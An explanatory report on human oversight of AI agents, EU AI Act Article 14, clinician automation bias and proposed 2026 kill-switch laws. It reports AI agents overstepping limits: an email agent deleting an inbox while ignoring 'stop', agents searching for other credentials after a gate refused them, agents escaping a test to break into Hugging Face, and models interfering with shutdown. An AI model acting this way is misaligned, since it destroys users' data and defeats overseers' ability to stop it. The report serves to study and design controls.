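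Mitchell and colleagues see a more basic problem than the number of prompts. A user has to pursue their own task while judging the agent's steps from a stream of plans, commands and results that arrives faster than anyone can read it. People under this load fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they also lose practice at the work itself, so "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions.

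They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, tired users will end up rewarding whatever is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Nobody has shown that this is happening with coding agents, but OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o makes it credible.

Anthropic replies that people can oversee an agent well without approving each step, as long as they can step in when it matters. It opposes rules requiring people to approve every action, because such rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The planted test supports this, since review that catches 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts is hardly worth the interruptions.

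The reply is less convincing about what should replace clicking to approve each action. A person can intervene only if they know what the agent is doing and understand it well enough to object, and Mitchell and colleagues expect these abilities to decline. Selective intervention also fails when an action is fast and irreversible.

Approval still makes sense for those actions, and there may be few enough of them to review properly. In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. The company's own model made that estimate from limited context, so the real share could be higher, but even three times as many would be manageable. Mitchell and colleagues make a compatible proposal to reserve approval for decisions that need human judgment and to present related actions together for review. They would also have reviewers write down their own view before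 they see the agent's, take breaks, and regularly do the work without AI. Both sides want people to make fewer and better decisions, and they disagree mainly about how much support people need to make them well.

### An agent that ignored "stop"

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an autonomous agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox instead. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it did not. "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote (Fortune, 2026). The agent was running on the Mac mini, and she ended the program there.

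PC Gamer reproduces Yue's post, dated 23 February. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted. These accounts all rely on Yue's own, but a safety specialist seems unlikely to have invented such an embarrassing story.

Yue's explanation, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), is that the agent lost her instruction to ask first during context compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows long, the software replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. In Yue's session, the shorter version apparently left out her instruction. That instruction and her order to stop were both messages in the conversation, so they worked only if the model processed them and complied. In Claude Code's permission system, by contrast,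 separate software holds a command until the user clicks to approve it.

At Knight most of the delay came from deciding what to do, and at Citigroup from noticing the error. Yue noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent while it was still deleting, and the delay came from getting it to stop. A faster kill switch would help a great deal in a case like this.

### Stopping the process or withdrawing its access

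A reliable way to stop an agent acts on something the model doesn't control. One option is to end the process, the running program that passes the model's commands to the computer. The operating system can do this regardless of the model's output. But somebody has to be able to reach the machine, as Yue found. Ending one process may also leave others running, such as a scheduled job the agent set up earlier or a second agent on another computer.

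Besides ending the agent's process, an operator can revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys it uses to log in to other services. An email provider, for example, then refuses the agent's requests wherever they come from. A user can often do this from a phone, through the account's security settings. Revocation doesn't protect files on the agent's own computer, and some services accept an old key until it expires, so the operator should find out beforehand how long revocation takes. If an agent is damaging an outside account, it is sensible to revoke its access before ending the process. Neither step affects the underlying model, which continues to serve other users.

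Revoking an agent's access key is not enough if the agent can find another. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tests four coding agents and compares written rules with a gate, a program that refuses forbidden requests. One agent tried to use an administrator's function that the gate classed as destructive. The gate refused it seven times, regardless of which key it used, including an administrator's key from a backup file. The agent disclosed these attempts in its final report. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent that couldn't log in began searching the computer's files for other keys.

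An agent should therefore have its own account, with only the access it needs, and no other credentials within reach. The gate also shows why forbidden actions should be blocked in the service or in front of it. With no gate and a neutral instruction file, the agents crossed a forbidden boundary in 4 of 60 runs. That rate is low, but it depends on the agent's restraint.

For an inbox like Yue's, the mail software could keep deleted messages in a folder for 30 days, prevent the agent from emptying that folder, and block more than 50 deletions an hour. If an agent deletes two messages a second and its owner needs three minutes to reach the computer, these limits would leave 50 messages in a folder from which the owner can restore them, instead of 360 lost. Before connecting the agent to anything valuable, the owner should also test whether they can stop it from a phone, away from the desk.

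## Europe's human oversight rule and the evidence from clinicians

Summer Yue could stop her email agent only by running to her computer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require better controls for AI systems classed as high-risk, which companies must build so that people can understand, overrule and stop them. The rule depends on people using these powers at the right moments. Clinicians are a fair test of whether people will, since they have years of training, the authority to disagree with software, and good reason to want the right answer.

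### What overseers must be able to do

The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. It puts the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, and must supply it in a way that enables the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

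1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
5. intervene, or stop the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

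The duty on automation bias is the weakest item on the list. A hospital could warn its radiologists that people trust software too much, and they could remember the warning and still rely on the software too heavily.

The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place, or do both. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, a company that sells software for detecting bleeding in head scans might make the software highlight suspicious areas, include an off switch, and state in the instructions that a radiologist must read every scan. The hospital then has to choose the radiologists, train them and give them enough time to read the scans. If it allows them 20 seconds per scan, the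 company's safeguards will achieve little. Article 14 sets no minimum time, although the "necessary support" required by Article 26 could reasonably include enough time.

These duties cover most of what an overseer needs. The exception is motivation, which Robodebt's staff lacked.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 adds a check for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude from this category a passport gate that only compares a traveller's face with the passport photo, but include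 one that also searches a criminal database for the face.

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly accepts 20 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 will get past both. But if 10 of the 100 involve faces so alike that anyone would accept them, and each reviewer accepts 10 of the other 90 at random, about 11 will get past both. The number rises towards 20 if the second reviewer can see that the first accepted the match.

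The word "separately" is therefore important, and a deployer would be wise to hide each reviewer's answer from the other. An explanatory recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both reviewers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a wrong match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

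### From when, and for which systems

Article 14 is not yet binding because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Software that helps clinicians read scans will probably fall under the later date.

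One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a system complies with a requirement if it conforms to the matching harmonised standard. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for how much oversight is enough. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guide to Article 14, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

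The list of high-risk uses in finance is short. *Annex I*, an appendix by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, reproduces the relevant part of the Act's Annex III. The Commission's draft adds examples of uses that fall outside the list.

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Judging a person's creditworthiness or setting their credit score | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | Excepted from the credit rule |
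| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Judging a company's creditworthiness from its accounts | No |
| Algorithmic trading | No |

The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only through a formal procedure. Even if Knight's router or Citigroup's order system had used AI, Article 14 would not have covered either. *The AI Act is coming for your trading system* (Glah, 2026) gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for most breaches of the AI Act by providers and deployers.

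### Adding a reviewer does not lower the risk class

Under the section on human involvement in the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid these duties by having a person sign off each decision. The class depends on the system's intended purpose, which a person's involvement does not change. A credit-scoring system therefore stays in the high-risk class even if a reviewer has full power to overturn its output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises the draft less strictly, saying that sign-off does not remove the duties if the person cannot in fact overturn the output.

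A reviewer who cannot override the system helps the provider even less. The system remains high-risk and also fails Article 14, which requires that the overseer be able to disregard, override or reverse the output.

The Act exempts some systems on the list because they hardly influence the decision. They may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, look for unusual patterns in past decisions, or prepare material for an assessment. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, but must document the reasons and register the system in an EU database. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Under the pattern-finding exemption, any change to the earlier human decision requires a "proper" review, which the Commission interprets to mean a meaningful and comprehensive one.

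The Commission's example of a preparatory task is a system that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions. A system that recommends an outcome for the particular applicant does not qualify, because the Commission considers that a specific recommendation plays a decisive role even when a person makes the decision. This classification assumes that people tend to follow recommendations, which is in tension with Article 14, the oversight rule, because it relies on the same people to reject recommendations that are wrong.

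The guidelines are not final. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Bauer still described it as a draft in September. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also promises separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which would be the natural place to explain what effective oversight means.

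### Forty clinicians and their knee scans

Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to diagnose ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament, which helps steady the knee, from MRI scans. In this randomised crossover study, each clinician worked both with and without the AI. Bauer reports that 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance were attributable to automation bias. A 2026 scoping review by Heudel and colleagues reports the same result.

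This figure is the share of clinicians' errors with AI that came from following it when it was wrong. It does not measure how many of the AI's wrong answers clinicians followed, or whether the AI made them less accurate. Suppose that clinicians reading 1,000 scans make 130 errors without AI. If they make 44 errors with AI, and 20 of those come from following it when it is wrong, automation bias accounts for 45.5% of the errors even though the AI has reduced the total by 86. If they make 220 errors with AI, and 100 come from following it, the share is also 45.5%, but the AI has increased the total by 90.

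The study is therefore good evidence that trained people accept wrong advice often enough to matter, but weaker evidence of how often they do, because it covers one injury and 40 people. Clinicians also don't always give the same answer when they read the same scan twice, so the AI may not have caused every change from a right answer to a wrong one. A torn ligament is a fairly definite finding, so the result may not carry over to a long written summary of a patient's history, where an omission is harder to notice.

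Bauer regards the result as a failure of Article 14's duty on automation bias that the rule anticipates but cannot prevent. It is fair to say that the rule anticipates this failure, but this one percentage is not enough to establish that the rule cannot prevent it. The figure does not show how many wrong answers the clinicians caught, or whether a better-designed display would have helped them catch more.

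The most important measure for Article 14 is how often overseers reject wrong advice. An experimenter can measure this by planting wrong advice, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its test of coding agents. A randomised trial that gives clinicians deliberately wrong advice tests the rule more directly than the knee figure does.

In a trial where a third of the advice is wrong, participants will probably become suspicious, so the trial may overstate how alert they would be on an ordinary ward, where the software is nearly always right. But participants who know that no patient is at risk may take less care.

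### Overriding advice that was right

Overseers can also make things worse by rejecting correct output. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce errors and biases. Under their most demanding definition of effective oversight, which they call synergy, people correct the system's mistakes and leave its good answers alone, and the two together do better than either would alone.

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Clinicians review them all, correct half of its 100 errors and spoil 5% of its right answers. They gain 50 cases and lose 45, for a net gain of 5. If they spoil 7% of the right answers, they lose 63, and the review leaves 13 more patients with a wrong answer than the AI would have done on its own. In general, review improves accuracy only if:

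share of errors corrected × AI's error rate > share of right answers spoiled × (1 − AI's error rate)

This gets harder as the AI improves, because clinicians have fewer errors to correct and more right answers they could wrongly change. In the table, clinicians correct half of the AI's errors and wrongly change 5% of its right answers, however accurate the AI is.

| AI right, per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net effect of review | Highest spoiling rate at which review breaks even |
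|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 50 | 45 | +5 | 5.6% |
| 950 | 25 | 47.5 | −22.5 | 2.6% |
| 980 | 10 | 49 | −39 | 1.0% |

Real clinicians would probably override a better system less often, which would reduce the damage. But they would probably also catch a smaller share of its errors as they got used to it being right.

The number of overrides does not show whether they did more good than harm. Clinicians override the AI 95 times in the first example and 113 times in the second, which would look much the same in a hospital's log. The EDPS checklist's advice to record every override is sound, but somebody also has to find out afterwards which ones were correct.

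Counting right and wrong answers also gives every mistake equal weight. When a clinician reviews an AI's reading of a head scan, wrongly rejecting "no bleeding" may lead to an unnecessary second scan, while wrongly rejecting "bleeding" may lead to the patient's death. If half of the AI's errors are missed bleeds and clinicians are good at catching those, the review may be well worth having even when it lowers overall accuracy. A hospital should decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake before it looks at the results.

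### What might make clinicians rely on AI less, or better

Each of the three remedies below has a plausible mechanism. Their figures are calculated by applying assumed rates to the same 1,000 cases, and only trials with clinicians can measure the real rates.

The Act requires training as the remedy, but its effect will depend on what the training teaches. A course that simply makes clinicians more suspicious might raise the number of errors they correct from 50 to 60, but if they also start to wrongly override 8% of the right answers, they lose 72 of those, and a net gain of 5 becomes a net loss of 12. A course on the specific system's faults, such as a tendency to misread scans of patients who have had surgery, might bring the same 10 extra corrections without the extra suspicion. An evaluation of training therefore has to count both kinds of error, because a clinician who rejects everything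 would get the highest marks on a test that contains only wrong advice.

The system can also show how certain it is about each case. Gaube and colleagues write only that communicating uncertainty "may be" a prerequisite for effective oversight, and that caution seems right. Suppose the AI marks 200 of the 1,000 cases as uncertain, and these contain 70 of its 100 errors. If clinicians review only those cases and behave as before, they correct 35 errors and change about 6 right answers to wrong ones, so the net gain rises from 5 to about 28. If the marks are no better than chance, the 200 cases contain 20 errors, and the net gain is 1. The benefit therefore depends on whether errors are concentrated in the marked cases. Even in the first scenario, the other 30 errors would reach patients unreviewed, so someone should still check a sample of the unmarked cases.

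The last option is an independent first judgement, in which the clinician records an answer before seeing the AI's and a second clinician reviews any case where the two disagree. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar first step for people who review AI agents. Suppose that the clinician alone is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, the question is yes or no, and the clinician's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The two will disagree in 220 cases and agree on the wrong answer in 15. If the second clinician settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, 44 of those cases will still be wrong, for a total of 59 errors, compared with 100 for the AI alone. If the clinician and the AI tend to misread the same scans, and are both wrong in 50 cases, the total is 80.

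This remedy looks the strongest of the three. It does not require the AI to detect its own errors, and it keeps clinicians in practice, which Bainbridge thought essential. It also records what each clinician thought before the software could influence them. But it saves no time on the first reading, and saving time is often why a hospital bought the software. Clinicians may also stick to an answer once they have written it down, and reject correct advice they would otherwise have accepted. A hospital could limit these drawbacks by using the procedure for a random tenth of cases, or for the diagnoses where a mistake would do most harm.

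### Critics and defenders of the rule

Bauer objects that nobody can see whether effective oversight exists. A report looks the same whether an expert checked it carefully or approved it without careful checking, and the expert's ability to catch errors gets worse when the system is good. A regulator can confirm that a hospital assigned someone to the task and trained them, but Bauer considers this a poor proxy for ability. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* similarly criticizes lawyers who treat a person's mere presence as oversight.

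Bauer would have firms that sell AI-assisted expert work back their claims with money, by promising to pay a set sum if the work fails. For this to make the client whole on average, the sum has to satisfy:

payment ≥ value of the work ÷ probability that the client can prove the failure

If the work is worth €100,000 and the client could prove 60% of failures, the promised payment must be at least about €167,000. Proof becomes harder when the person checking the work uses a tool built on the AI model that produced it, because the tool is likely to share the model's mistakes. A court that refuses to enforce more than the actual loss would limit the payment to €100,000, which makes the promise worth only €60,000 on average. English courts may allow a larger sum if it protects a legitimate interest. Bauer thinks that keeping capable people behind an AI system could count as a legitimate interest,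 but he knows of no court that has accepted this.

Bauer's proposal rewards results instead of paperwork, but it suits a contract between two companies better than a patient, who doesn't negotiate terms with the hospital. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, also calibrated his model from legal sources and earlier work, not from data on real contracts. Patients will have to rely more on general liability law. The EU dropped its planned AI liability directive in February 2025, but its revised rules on defective products, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, make it easier to establish a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

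Another criticism concerns who takes the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent, which creates an illusion of control. If a radiologist with 20 seconds per scan approves a wrong result, the hospital can say that a qualified person approved it, even though the radiologist had no real chance of catching the mistake.

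Defenders of the rule mostly accept these criticisms and conclude that oversight needs to be done properly. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, argues for giving the human in the loop a real role, and expects oversight to cost a little at first and save a great deal later. Glah reads Article 14 as requiring control that works in practice, so a kill switch described in a manual is not enough if nobody can use it when the system misbehaves. He adds that the rule does not require a person to approve every action, a requirement that would probably lead to the approval fatigue seen with coding agents.

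A better defence is that overseers do more than catch single errors. Gaube and colleagues also count handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Suppose a faulty update leaves the AI from the earlier example right in only 500 of 1,000 cases. The clinicians who spoiled 7% of its right answers, and did net harm on an ordinary day, would now correct 250 errors and spoil 35 right answers. They would also notice that something was badly wrong and could stop the system, which would protect every later patient from its errors. On this view, a hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy on ordinary days in return for protection when the system fails. How much lower depends on how often such failures occur and whether an automatic alarm would catch them sooner.

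Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. A radiologist corrects one patient's report, developers look for a gradual decline over many cases and retrain the model, and a compliance officer makes sure that the developers do so. If the radiologist accepts a wrong answer, a senior colleague who audits a sample of cases may still notice the pattern. Article 14 allows this because it lets providers and deployers choose measures that match the risk.

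Both sides would benefit from a way to measure whether oversight works. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on real effectiveness. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists and that staff attended a course, but not whether clinicians wrongly change 5% or 7% of right answers, and in the example that difference determines whether their review helps or harms.

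A large enough experiment can measure how often clinicians spoil correct answers. If clinicians at one hospital spoil 10 of 200 correct answers in a test, their true rate could be from about 2.5% to 9%. If they spoil 100 of 2,000, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%. Few hospitals could run a test of that size alone, but several that use the same software could share one set of cases and pool their results, provided their clinicians work under similar conditions. The software's provider is well placed to organise this because it already has to specify oversight measures for its customers.

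## Proposals for an emergency shutdown of AI models

The stop button in Article 14 lets one organisation halt the system it uses. In 2026, politicians proposed ways to shut down an entire AI model for everyone who uses it. In July, autonomous agents built on OpenAI models prompted the debate by leaving a test environment and breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By late November, none of the American proposals had become law. The British government rejected an amendment that would have created last-resort shutdown powers.

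### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in the text Lieu posted, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

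These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. The Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that at least one of the following had happened:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
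- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the bill's target as systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is broader, because it also covers a loss of control that does no damage. This lets the Secretary act before anyone is hurt, but it could also cover a minor fault that lasted ten seconds. The main restraint is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident.

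The bill excludes incidents that occur during red-teaming (testing in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not cover the event that prompted it. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's systems, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the company's lawyers could reply that the breach still falls under that term. Congress could settle the matter by excluding only incidents whose effects stay inside the test.

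A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. If it earned $50 billion a year from its models, the fine would be about 15% of its daily revenue, so paying might be cheaper than shutting down. The Attorney General could also go to court to enforce the order, which would probably be the more serious threat.

On 26 November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the current term ended in January.

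### Kennedy's bill and California's plans

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Republican Senator John Kennedy, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and make the developer, not the federal government, responsible for using it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could mean further delay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported that senators did not expect any of that month's AI bills to move.

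Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order gives nobody the power to shut anything down, although headlines called it a kill switch order. It told a state agency to advise by 16 November on several possible changes to the law. One would require a kill switch for frontier models, the most advanced ones, and ongoing verification by an independent organisation that the switch works. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that in 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a full shutdown.

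The agency's recommendations go further than the order. They would let state officials order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu news agency report. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the shutdown order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* adds the condition that the developer cannot or will not contain the danger itself. The recommendations would also let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even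 stronger* (2026).

On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. The legislature was not due back in Sacramento until 7 December, which left it about two weeks.

| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | Of what | Trigger | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Systems above the cost and revenue thresholds | A listed incident has occurred | In committee |
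| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | No official; the developer decides | Advanced models sold in the US | Left to the developer | Blocked on 16 September |
| Newsom's executive order | Nobody | Frontier models, as a subject for advice | None | Signed; agency has given its advice |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Advanced models that pose a catastrophic threat | Imminent danger that the developer cannot or will not contain | Legislation drafted, not passed |

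### Would the switch work?

Sterz and colleagues' warning about stop buttons that do nothing also applies to whole models. The House bill does not require anyone to test the shutdown mechanism before an emergency. The Department of Homeland Security would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. It would also check that a company had obeyed a shutdown order, but by then a faulty mechanism would already have failed.

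Another clause weakens the requirement by excusing a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company could therefore find out during an emergency that its switch was broken, repair it three weeks later and owe no fine.

Defects in a shutdown command are easy to overlook. If a developer runs a model on 5,000 servers and the command works on 99.9% of them, five servers will keep running the model. The developer could find these five by testing 50 servers at a time during quiet hours, after moving each batch's work to other servers. It would also need to rehearse the whole sequence on a duplicate system, because a command that works on 50 servers may overload the network when sent to all 5,000.

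California's approach is better on this point. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a recommendation that developers of large systems demonstrate they can shut those systems down in an emergency. But the independent organisations that would verify this are not ready. The executive order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria that applicants for the role must meet.

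The organisations' independence is also in question. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with those companies. The recommendations suggest that the state consider choosing the auditor for each evaluation, which would remove some of the pressure. The same arrangement would suit kill-switch tests, which could be expensive for a company to fail.

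A working switch is also of little use if the government learns of the incident too late. Under the House bill, a company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. California's recommendations would cut the state's 15-day limit for critical incidents to 48 hours. If a system did $1 million of harm an hour and the company reported at the deadline, the harm before the report would be $360 million under the longer limit and $48 million under the shorter one. Victims may report the harm sooner, but they may not know which model was responsible.

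### What a shutdown has to reach

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which many computers can load and run at the same time. The program that carries out an agent's commands often runs elsewhere, on a customer's own computer. A complete shutdown has to deal with four things:

1. The running model. The developer has to stop every server that runs it, including any that belong to cloud companies offering the model to their own customers.
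2. Each agent's credentials and network access. When the model stops responding, the agent's program may still be running and logged in to other services. Some of these programs switch to another company's model if the first is unavailable, in which case the agent carries on.
3. Instructions the agent has already sent. A scheduled job, a queued email or a payment order no longer needs the model.
4. Copies that other people run. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, and so can a thief who has copied a private one.

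The House bill deals mainly with the first. A developer could also cut off a particular customer's access to the model, but only the customer or its bank could cancel a password that the bank had issued to an agent. The bill helps a little by requiring the developer to tell users about a shutdown order where practicable, which would give them a reason to check for anything left unfinished. It also requires the developer to preserve the weights and operating records so that investigators can find out what happened.

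Openly released models are the hardest to shut down, because no one has full control of them after release. The bill covers companies that provide access through a hosted service, an API or something similar, which may not include offering a model as a downloadable file. Even if the bill did apply, a shutdown order could not retrieve copies already downloaded. Cloud companies could refuse to run the model and other services could block its agents, but this would be slow, and a determined user could rent or buy computers elsewhere.

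Lieu bases his argument for urgency on closed-weight models, which developers can still stop because they keep the weights to themselves. "Advanced closed-weight models are already doing" unauthorised hacks, he said on CNBC, as quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Apart from its exclusion for tests, the bill is therefore a reasonable match for the incidents that prompted it, but it would do much less if a comparable open model became available.

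### A payment that outlives its agent

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. At 10:00, the agent instructs the bank to pay an $80,000 invoice at 16:00. At 10:05, it identifies the invoice as a duplicate and starts preparing a cancellation. At 10:06, the model's developer shuts it down because of an incident at another company. The cancellation never goes out, and at 16:00 the bank pays the invoice a second time.

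The bank has made no mistake, because it received a valid instruction from an authorised account. If the manufacturer revokes the agent's credentials at 10:10, the agent can't send new instructions, but a bank that checks credentials only when an instruction arrives will still make the payment. Ending the agent's program doesn't stop the payment either. In this case the shutdown caused the loss, since the agent would otherwise have corrected its error.

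After a manufacturer shuts down an AI model, an employee can still cancel a payment that the agent has ordered, but only if the employee knows about it before the bank's deadline. The manufacturer therefore needs a list of every instruction from the agent that is still pending. Ordinary software should keep this list, because the agent's own record may be inaccessible once the model is off.

The bank could also check the agent's authority again at 16:00 and hold the payment if the manufacturer has withdrawn that authority. This is safer but delays legitimate payments. If 40 payments are waiting and 39 are correct, holding all of them might leave 39 suppliers unpaid that day. An employee who spends three minutes on each could review all 40 in two hours and release the correct ones before the deadline. One employee could not review 4,000 payments in time, so the manufacturer would have to decide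 beforehand which kinds to release without review. The kill functionality that EU trading firms must have is a limited version of this ability to stop pending transactions.

### Where the control should sit

In experiments, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a shutdown control should work without the model's cooperation, and neither the model nor its agents should be able to change it. A separate system that cuts off the servers meets this standard if no agent has an account on it.

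A developer can easily lose this separation if it uses AI agents to maintain its servers, because the agents may have permission to edit the software that carries out a shutdown. An agent instructed to keep a service running might also restart a server that an employee has just switched off, and conventional software that restarts failed programs would do the same. The shutdown system should therefore withdraw permission to restart before it stops anything, and restoring it should require a staff decision.

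The House bill makes interference with a shutdown grounds for an emergency order. But the order goes to the company whose shutdown attempt has just failed, so the company needs a second shutdown method that does not share the first one's weaknesses. If the first is a software command, the second could be an agreement with the data centre to disconnect the servers from the network.

Under both the House bill and California's recommendations, officials would order a shutdown and the company would carry it out. This adds some delay but is probably safer than giving the government direct control, because a system that let one government office turn off several companies' models would be an attractive target for attackers.

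### Objections to the shutdown powers

Rand Paul objected that Kennedy's bill was too open-ended and asked whether it would require doctors to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. Under the House bill's thresholds, a small company that makes such software would not need a switch, but its product would stop working if it relied on a model that the government had shut down.

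Lieu and Moran's bill partly addresses this concern. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as the options of slowing a model down, disabling a single capability, or moving services to a backup or an earlier version. But requiring the Secretary to consider backups does not ensure that they exist, and hospitals need a tested fallback as much as banks do, whether or not the bill passes.

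Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), thinks a shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve a real emergency. For example, an official might exaggerate an incident to punish a company that criticised the government.

Lieu replies that the government has already taken models offline with less suitable powers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive after concluding that Anthropic's safeguards were insufficient, and the company's two most powerful models went offline. Lieu complains that the government had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the government would lack such a power without the bill. It is less reassuring about abuse, because the bill leaves export controls in place,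 and an official who wanted to avoid the bill's conditions could use those controls again.

The bill's safeguards are mixed. The Secretary would have to explain each order to Congress, and the company could ask a federal appeals court to review it. The company could also petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the Secretary is the official who gave the order. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the petition would fail if the Secretary did not respond within five days. The bill also sets no date or condition for an order to end. California's recommendations are stronger on these points, because officials would have to lift an order once the danger had passed, and a developer could ask a court to suspend it temporarily.

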